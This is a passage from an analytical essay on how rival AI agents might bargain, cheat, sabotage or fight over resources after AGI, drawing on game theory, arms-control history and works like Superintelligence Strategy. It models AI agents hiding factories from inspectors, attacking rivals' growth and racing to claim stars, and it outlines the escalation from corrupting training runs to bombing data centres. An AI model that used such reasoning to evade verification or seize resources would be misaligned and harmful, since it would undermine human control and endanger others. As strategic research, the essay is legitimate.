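Agents that mind the waste need a rule for dividing the resource before they can agree to stop racing. An even split is an obvious choice if they are equals, but suppose A gets three times as much effect from each unit it spends. In the standard contest over 100 units, each then spends 18.75, so together they waste 37.5. A wins 75 of the units and is left with 56.25 after its spending, while B wins 25 and is left with 6.25. Both would therefore do better than racing under any split that gives A between 56.25 and 93.75 units.

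That is a wide range to argue over. The shares that the race would have produced, 75 and 25, fall inside it and might be easy to agree on. But A could reasonably ask for 90, and B would still gain by accepting. Fearon's argument implies that long-lived agents may hold out for better terms.

Uncertainty about who will win can make agreement easier. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) considers two powers with an equal chance of winning 10,000 units, where the loser is left with 1. If both have logarithmic utility, each values the gamble the same as a certain 100 units. An agreement to take 5,000 each would therefore give each power fifty times what the gamble is worth to it.

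A deal becomes harder to reach as the winner becomes clearer. In this example, a power that thinks it has more than about a 92 percent chance of winning will refuse an even split, though it might still accept a larger share. Forethought therefore argues that both sides should prefer an early deal to a late one, but acknowledges that early deals carry serious risks because the parties understand less about what they are giving up.

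Agents with linear utility have no such reason to insure each other. The same gamble is worth 5,000.5 units to them, slightly more than the even split.

Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* similarly predicts very large gains from trade in general when agents want different things. A group that cares mainly about the Milky Way could keep it and let another group have all the other galaxies, and each would get nearly everything it wanted. Agents could also trade on differences they may have in how soon they want resources or how much risk they accept. With very capable AI, they could find such deals with little effort and write contracts that neither side can break.

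The gains are much smaller between agents that want as much as possible of different things and don't care when or where they get it. If one wants every star turned into its preferred kind of computer and the other prefers a different kind, there may be no design that comes close to satisfying both. Agents with similar goals can be especially hard to reconcile. In Forethought's example, two people who both value worship but follow different gods have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist.

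This argument is a good reason not to expect much from swapping resources, but it doesn't apply to ending a race. Two agents with linear utility and completely incompatible goals would each keep 50 units instead of 25 if they stopped competing for the 100. Both would benefit as long as each prefers having more resources to use.

Bargaining can also encourage threats. An agent that cares little about waste could refuse to stop racing unless the others compensate it, or could start a race to be compensated for ending it. Forethought worries that agents with good values would be less willing to make threats and could lose most of their resources to those that make them. If agents sometimes carried out their threats, the damage could outweigh the gains from trade. *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* adds that threats might be quite hard to prevent. A rule against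 compensating agents for restraint would help only if agents could distinguish a threat from an honest offer to divide the savings.

### Checking and punishing

Once the parties have a rule for shares, they have to make sure everyone follows it. Forethought suggests that rivals could grow in proportion to each other and retaliate against anyone who grows too fast. This works only if each can observe the other's resources and capabilities, no single violation is decisive, and both care enough about the future. Forethought models this approach on the arms control treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union, which relied on satellites and on-site inspections.

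Fast growth makes it harder to check compliance with an agreement. If industry doubles every month, an agent that hides a factory can gain a lead by expanding it eightfold in three months, so inspectors would have to find violations while they were still small. Large projects are easier to detect because their solar collectors radiate heat, which astronomers already look for around other stars. But by the time a project is that large, the agreement may have failed.

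Punishing a cheat is also difficult, because invulnerable agents with secure holdings cannot threaten to destroy or disable each other. During the Cold War, each side could threaten to destroy the other, and the treaty limiting missile defences kept that threat credible. Forethought suggests that AI rivals might similarly want to keep a way of disabling each other's capabilities. Invulnerable agents can still refuse to trade with a cheat or start racing again.

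The threat of returning to the race can be enough to hold two agents to an agreement not to spend. Suppose they divide a new prize of 100 units every round, and have agreed to spend nothing and take 50 each. An agent that breaks the agreement can take nearly all 100 units once. After that, both return to the ordinary contest, and each nets 25 units a round. Keeping the agreement is better if each agent values the next round at least two thirds as much as the current one, as a patient agent would.

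But this calculation assumes that there is always another round. Unclaimed resources run out, and half of them may still be free one doubling before the end. Cheating in that last round offers the largest prize, and the cheat has no later prizes to lose. If both sides expect the agreement to collapse then, the threat of ending it won't deter cheating in the round before or, by the same reasoning, in any earlier round. A threat to stop trading might still deter cheating, but only by a side that needs to trade.

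Distance causes similar trouble. If an agent ten light-years away breaks the agreement, the others find out ten years later. By then, any probes it launched at nearly the speed of light are too far ahead to catch. The others could punish the cheat only through what it left behind, so an agent that had moved everything it valued to the frontier would have little to lose.

Hanson thinks coordination is possible at first, while industry near Earth is still growing and improving quickly, because richer and more advanced ships could overtake anyone who broke the rules by leaving early. Once that growth slows and enough settlers with different goals are moving away fast enough, Hanson writes, "the competition genie would be out of the bottle." His earlier model makes this more worrying because, in the cases he could solve, settlers selected for speed don't leave until growth at home has started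 to slow. The race between the stars would then begin at about the time the ability to police it was disappearing.

To survive this, an agreement would need something stronger than retaliation. Forethought suggests that each side could build AI systems that enforce the terms even against their builder's interests. Rivals could put such a system into every probe before launch, so that no probe would land at a star reserved for someone else. They would have to inspect the probes and trust that nobody was secretly building others. A side with a large lead might also be unwilling or unable to bind itself. Forethought also mentions more modest deals that expire after a time or cover only certain resources. These are easier to accept, but if a deal expires before the last resources are claimed, rivals could still race for the largest prize.

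Commenting on finm's *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* (2026), one reader argued that dividing the universe between two camps would create too much risk of war, threats and wasting shared resources. He would prefer the United States and China to build a single superintelligence together, with each having some influence over its goals. A single agent would have no rival to race, and it could enforce the agreement that created it. The two countries would still have to trust each other while they built it, and either could gain a great deal by secretly building its own. Another reader thought that if the two were willing to cooperate this closely, they should first agree not to build a superintelligence until people broadly agreed that they knew how to make it safe.

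## Whether the prospect of lasting marginalization brings attack back

If rivals cannot agree to slow down, one of them may expect to end up with a very small share of resources. It cannot destroy the leader, but it may be able to wreck factories the leader is still building, or probes that have not yet landed. Whether it would try depends on how bad a small share would be for it and on whether the leader can credibly offer something better.

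### What a small share is worth

One percent of the Sun's output is about 3.8 × 10²⁴ watts, roughly 200 billion times the power that people used in 2019. An agent with that much energy could have very little influence in the solar system and still be far richer than all of humanity is today.

A one percent share is plenty for many goals. An agent that wants to keep ten billion people comfortable, or to preserve everything humans have written, would gain little from the other 99 percent. But it would have to limit its own numbers, because population growth could eventually push income per person back to subsistence, as Assadi points out in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* If a population the size of today's owned one percent of the Sun's output, its energy per person would fall back to today's level after the population had doubled fewer than 40 times.

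A small share is much less consoling to an agent that wants as many stars as possible to hold its preferred kind of computer, because a one percent share means losing 99 percent of what it could have had. Wealth may not help much either if the agent's goal concerns what others do, such as preventing anyone from simulating minds that suffer. The agent could pay the leader to comply, but if complying would reduce the leader's output by a tenth, an agent with one percent of the total doesn't own enough to make up the loss.

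Small states often have influence because they can do damage. Assadi's example is North Korea. Its economy is about a twentieth the size of South Korea's, but it has far more than a twentieth of South Korea's political influence because it has nuclear weapons and could shell Seoul. A small agent facing an invulnerable leader would have much less leverage of this kind, so marginalization could go further among agents that can't destroy each other than it does among states.

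Great wealth might still make the smaller agent less willing to fight. Assadi cites work by Ben Garfinkel on two effects of prosperity. A richer neighbour is a more tempting target, but someone who is already rich gains less from each extra dollar. Garfinkel argues from evidence about people that the second effect is stronger, so prosperity makes conflict less appealing. Assadi warns that this depends on modern human psychology, which could change and which other agents may not share.

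Whether an agent should gamble for more resources depends heavily on the shape of its utility function. Suppose an agent with 1 percent of the Sun's output can try for 50 percent, but failure would leave it with only as much power as humanity used in 2019. If its utility is linear, it should try when the chance of success is above 2 percent, but if its utility is logarithmic, the chance must be above about 87 percent.

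But an invulnerable agent would lose much less than this if its attack failed. If the leader can neither eliminate it nor seize its holdings in revenge, the agent loses only the resources it spent on the attack. If it spent half its resources, the agent with logarithmic utility should attack at any chance of success above 15 percent. Having less to fear from retaliation can therefore make the weaker side more willing to attack.

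### Why a promise from the leader may not be enough

A leader that wants to avoid an attack can offer its rival a larger share. Fighting uses up resources, so there should usually be some division that both sides prefer to a fight. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, asks why states sometimes fight anyway. Many explanations rely on each side's uncertainty about the other's strength or resolve. Powell doubts that this explains wars that last for years, because both sides usually know these things by then. He puts more weight on commitment problems, in which a deal better than fighting exists but the parties can't bind themselves to keep it.

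Suppose A and B will eventually divide 100 units of unclaimed resources. A is growing faster, so B expects to get only 5. B could use 10 units to attack A's industry, with an even chance of slowing A enough for B to get 40. If the attack fails, B still gets 5. Attacking therefore leaves B with an average of 12.5 units (half of 40, plus half of 5, minus the 10 used in the attack), compared with 5 if it doesn't attack.

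| Outcome | B's expected units | A's expected units |
|---|---|---|
| No attack and no deal | 5 | 95 |
| B attacks | 12.5 | 77.5 |
| A promises B 13 and pays | 13 | 87 |
| A promises B 13 and breaks the promise | 5 | 95 |

A deal that gives B 13 units is better for both sides than an attack. But B has to decide whether to attack now, while it can still do damage, and A delivers its side of the deal later, when it can gain 8 units by breaking its promise and B may be too weak to punish it. Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* describes the same difficulty between states. The rising state would like to give a guarantee and the declining state would like to accept one, but both know it will be worthless once the rising state is dominant.

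B should accept the offer of 13 only if it is at least 94 percent sure that A will deliver. If A offers 20, B needs to be only 50 percent sure. A larger offer therefore requires less trust, but it also gives A more to gain by cheating, since breaking a promise of 20 leaves it 15 units better off.

A could hand over resources in advance, but only from what it has today, which may be tiny compared with what they will later divide. In Powell's analysis, if power shifts far enough and fast enough, the side that becomes stronger is certain to want to break its promise. The other side foresees this and uses its power while it still can.

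Secure holdings offer a partial solution. If A lets B claim 13 units first, A can't profitably take them back, so B no longer has to trust A. This works for asteroids that B can reach today, but not for distant galaxies that neither agent will reach for millions of years.

A deposit might help with those. Assadi describes a proposal by Jon Hovi and colleagues that countries signing environmental treaties should put large sums in escrow, which they would lose if they didn't comply. In the example, A would have to deposit more than 8 units with someone neither side could rob or bribe.

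The agents could also build machines together to enforce the deal, but each would have to trust its own ability to find any flaws that a very capable rival had hidden in them. Assadi points to a 2015 programming contest in which entrants wrote software for checking nuclear warheads. The programs looked honest to expert judges but contained a hidden flaw, and the winning one could accept an object with very little fissile material as a genuine warhead.

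### When a shift in power leads to war

*Preventive War as a Result of Long-Term Shifts in Power* (2015) presents a model in which even slow shifts in power can lead to war if they persist, sometimes after a delay. If B would otherwise lose one unit a year for 40 years, an attack that uses up 10 units may well be worth making to prevent the whole loss, though not to prevent a single year's. An agent that plans over centuries would count the whole loss, while a government might leave most of it to its successors.

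Whether B can see what A is doing also matters. In *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War?*, Monteiro summarises a paper he wrote with Alexandre Debs about states that choose to invest in military power. In their model, a state won't invest if its rival is certain to see the investment and attack. Preventive war over such an investment can therefore happen only if the rival is unsure whether the state is investing.

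In the example, A might slow down enough to leave B with 15 units, which is more than B expects from an attack. A would then get 85. If A instead grew at full speed in secret, it would get 95 if B failed to notice, but an average of 77.5 if B noticed in time and attacked. A should slow down if it thinks B has more than a 57 percent chance of noticing in time.

*Domestic Structure and Preventive War* (2011) points out that power shifts have only sometimes led to war, and that some declining states have instead accommodated the rising state, formed defensive alliances or built up their own strength. It attributes the difference to whether the states are democracies, a distinction with no obvious counterpart among AI agents. Still, an agent in B's position might look for allies, especially if several others expect the same leader to marginalize them.

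### What B would attack

Because A survives the attack, it can rebuild. If A's industry doubles every month, destroying 99.9 percent of it sets A back by about ten months. A grows faster than B, so it would eventually regain its lead if there were always more resources to claim. B gains permanently only if everything within reach is claimed before A regains its lead.

B would therefore try to limit A's growth and its access to new resources, and would have little reason to hunt for backup copies of A's software. It could target chip plants, factories under construction, probes in flight, and suppliers that A can't yet replace. It could also block A's launches.

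Powell also describes states that go to war because deterring an enemy forever would cost more than trying to eliminate the threat. This reason should be weak between invulnerable agents, because the enemy would survive the war. B might attack to gain time, but it would still expect to keep devoting resources to its own defence.

Factories that are secure against conquest may still be exposed to attack by B, because Sandberg's scorched-earth threat deters only an invader that wants to use the factories. B just wants A to stop growing, so B would get what it wanted if A burned its own factories.

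### The proposal to sabotage rival AI projects

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that states already have the means and the motive to attack a rival's growth in this way. A state that tries to build superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, would endanger everyone if it lost control of the AI and could dominate its rivals if it kept control. Its rivals would therefore disable the project before it was finished, and a state that expects this has less reason to start. Hendrycks and colleagues call this standoff mutual assured AI malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War.

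Hendrycks and colleagues describe a series of escalating attacks that starts with spying. A state could then use hackers or insiders to corrupt training data or quietly degrade a training run, much as the Stuxnet computer worm damaged Iran's nuclear enrichment programme. If that failed, it could launch an open cyberattack on a data centre's cooling or power supply, then bomb the centre itself, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues think bombing would probably be unnecessary.

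They also doubt that a state could protect its project. A data centre deep underground would take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one and could bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. It would be hard to cool and harder to expand, insiders could still sabotage it, and rivals could attack during construction.

To keep the standoff stable, "Superintelligence Strategy" recommends making clear to everyone in advance how attacks would escalate, building data centres away from cities, and inspecting projects so that rivals can tell a dangerous one from an ordinary consumer service. It also proposes that states agree not to fortify their data centres, modelled on the Cold War treaty that limited missile defences. The standoff therefore depends on keeping growth easy to attack. Two AI agents could make a similar bargain, but each would have to make its holdings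 less secure and check that the other was not hiding factories.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) accepts that mutual deterrence of this kind would slow AI development on both sides, but warns that it could become dangerously unstable. AI may improve surveillance so much that covert sabotage stops working. If projects also become very resistant to cyberattacks, only the threat of missiles would remain. Better protection could therefore remove the milder options first and leave a worried rival to choose between a violent attack and no attack.

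Sabotage can also come too late. An attacker can corrupt a training run, but once the finished weights exist in many places, damaging a data centre only reduces the number of copies that can run. Power therefore shifts as the leader becomes invulnerable, and a rival may attack because the leader is about to become safe.

Hendrycks and colleagues give two Cold War examples of similar thinking. Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. Neither attack happened, so the cases show that people take preventive attack seriously but are poor evidence that states usually carry it out.

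The proposal describes in detail how to attack a rival's growth, but the states in it also fear for their survival. It is therefore much less informative about whether an agent that could not be destroyed would launch such an attack.

### Whether safety can survive a widening gap

The leader, A, might also attack. Suppose B spends a tenth of its resources on defence, and A has to spend 20 times that amount to overcome it. The table shows how much A would have to spend on an attack as its lead grows.

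| B's resources | B's spending on defence | Cost of an attack to A | A's resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 4 | 80 | 60 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 10 | 95 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 2 | 99 |

An attack always uses up twice the resources B owns, so A can't gain from one however rich it becomes. When B has 40 units, A doesn't have enough to attack, but when B has 1, an attack uses only about 2 percent of A's resources. A wide gap could therefore leave B safe from a leader that wants more resources but exposed to one that wants B gone for some other reason.

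A technological lead is more dangerous than a lead in resources. If better weapons cut A's cost of attacking from 20 times B's defence spending to 5 times, A could take B's resources for half of what they are worth. B could respond by spending more on defence, but it would then have less to invest, which would widen the gap. Some defences, such as a network of sensors watching every direction, may also have a minimum cost that a very small agent can't meet.

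### War between galaxies

Nobody knows what resources attack or defence would take with mature technology, but Millidge (2025), an AI researcher, has made a detailed attempt to compare them. He imagines a war between the Milky Way and Andromeda, which are 2.5 million light-years apart. Each galaxy belongs to a single civilisation that has nothing useful left to invent. He assumes no new physics and warns that he could easily be wrong about details because he is not a physicist.

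An attacker could combine lasers from across its galaxy into one beam of about 10³⁵ watts, enough to break up the Earth in a thousandth of a second. The target would get no warning, because nothing travels faster than light. But the attacker would see the target as it was 2.5 million years ago, and the beam would take another 2.5 million years to arrive. It could hit stars and planets, whose orbits are predictable, but would almost certainly miss habitats that changed course at random.

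Focusing the beam would also be harder than Millidge suggests. He proposes apertures thousands of kilometres wide to hit targets a few hundred kilometres across. But he also calculates that seeing a one-kilometre detail in Andromeda would take a telescope array 100 times as wide as the distance from the Earth to the Sun. By the same optics, focusing a beam on a spot 300 kilometres wide at that distance would take an aperture of about 50 million kilometres. *Is space warfare really defense-dominant?*, an anonymous critique, also alleges a very large error in the optics but says his conclusion may survive it. The correction makes long-range attacks harder, which favours the defender.

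Projectiles moving at close to the speed of light can correct their aim as they approach, but they give the defender time to react. One travelling at 90 percent of the speed of light could give about a quarter of a million years of warning if the defender saw the launch. The defender can deflect it instead of destroying it. A sideways push of three centimetres per second, applied one light-year away, makes it miss by about 1,000 kilometres, but the defender also has to disable its steering so that it can't correct its course. Millidge expects lasers to do both with far less energy than the attacker spent on the launch.

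Invasion ships have to slow down when they arrive, and their exhaust would be visible for thousands of years. They would then face an industry that was already running, while their own supplies were millions of years away. Millidge concludes that an attacker could do serious damage but would probably use up more resources than it could gain.

Being this hard to destroy would slow the defender's growth. It would have to move its industry away from stars and spread its computers across a galaxy, where they would exchange signals more slowly than if they were packed together. An agent that prepared for war might therefore fall behind one that didn't. An agent that stayed near its stars would be more productive but could lose most of what it had built in one surprise attack.

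### Why nearby rivals are less safe

Millidge allows several exceptions. An attacker that hates the defender might fight even at a loss and could keep up a siege indefinitely. A young or unprepared civilisation, with its industry crowded around stars, could fall to a first strike that takes few resources. He expects the defender to have only a small advantage between neighbouring stars, or between factions within one galaxy.

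Rival AI agents that began on Earth would be much closer together than that. Light takes about eight minutes to travel from the Sun to the Earth, so an attacker aiming a laser over that distance would be using information 16 minutes old when its beam arrived, compared with five million years old between galaxies. A solar collector accelerating at a thousandth of Earth's gravity would move less than five kilometres in that time. A Dyson swarm is also the kind of target that Millidge would tell a defender not to depend on.

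Agents would decide much of who owns what while they were still close together. Wiblin, who presents Millidge's argument for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, expects a relatively short period of settlement to determine how the universe's resources are divided, because whoever takes a galaxy first will probably keep it. Millidge thinks there may be short wars early in a galaxy's history if several groups reach it at about the same time. If defence were strong later, these early wars would be more tempting, because the winner could keep what it gained.

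Cyberattacks add to the danger. Hendrycks and colleagues think attackers currently have a strong advantage against critical infrastructure. Millidge expects defenders to have the advantage in the long run, partly because the mathematics of encryption favours them. Both could be right, in which case AI agents would be easiest to attack early on, when the most resources are still unclaimed.

There might be no defence against some weapons at any distance. In vacuum decay, which may not be possible, a very high-energy experiment would tip empty space into a more stable state that spread at the speed of light and destroyed everything it reached. Triggering it would not help an agent gain share, because it would destroy the agent's own surroundings too. But a marginalized agent that could threaten to trigger it would regain influence like that which nuclear weapons give North Korea, and no agent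 within reach would be invulnerable any longer.

### When an agent could ignore its rivals

Assadi argues that a strong and stable defensive advantage could free a group from competition. The group could then keep a way of life that would otherwise lose out, without a world government or an agreement with its rivals. His historical example is hunter-gatherers on remote islands, perhaps including the Andamanese in the Indian Ocean. Farmers displaced hunter-gatherers from fertile land on the major continents but could not compete with these islanders until ships could reach them.

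For an AI agent to ignore a faster rival in this way, its holdings would have to be safe from destruction as well as seizure. Survival would not be enough, because an agent reduced to a few hidden copies would have no way of life to protect. It would also need enough resources to defend itself, so it might have to compete hard at first and settle down later. Assadi notes that this could mean giving up present consumption for benefits in the distant future, which people may not be willing to do.

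The agent would also have to be content with what it holds. Strong defence might protect its own territory, but would give it no influence over anyone else's. That could satisfy an agent that wants a comfortable life for a fixed population, but not one that wants to stop others from causing suffering. The agent would have to stay content too, because if it later wanted more, there might be nothing left to claim.

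Finally, the agent's safety must last. The islanders were protected only while other people's technology was limited. Even a one-in-a-million chance per year of losing protection adds up to a 63 percent chance over a million years. An agent that doesn't care about its rival's size would therefore still have to watch the rival's research, at least until there was nothing important left to discover. Assadi thinks it is unclear whether technology will ultimately favour defence.

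Distance may eventually make some agents permanently safe from each other. As the universe expands, separate groups of galaxies will become unable to affect each other. Assadi expects this to take tens of billions of years, and Sandberg estimates about 100 billion. Agents within the same group would not get this protection.
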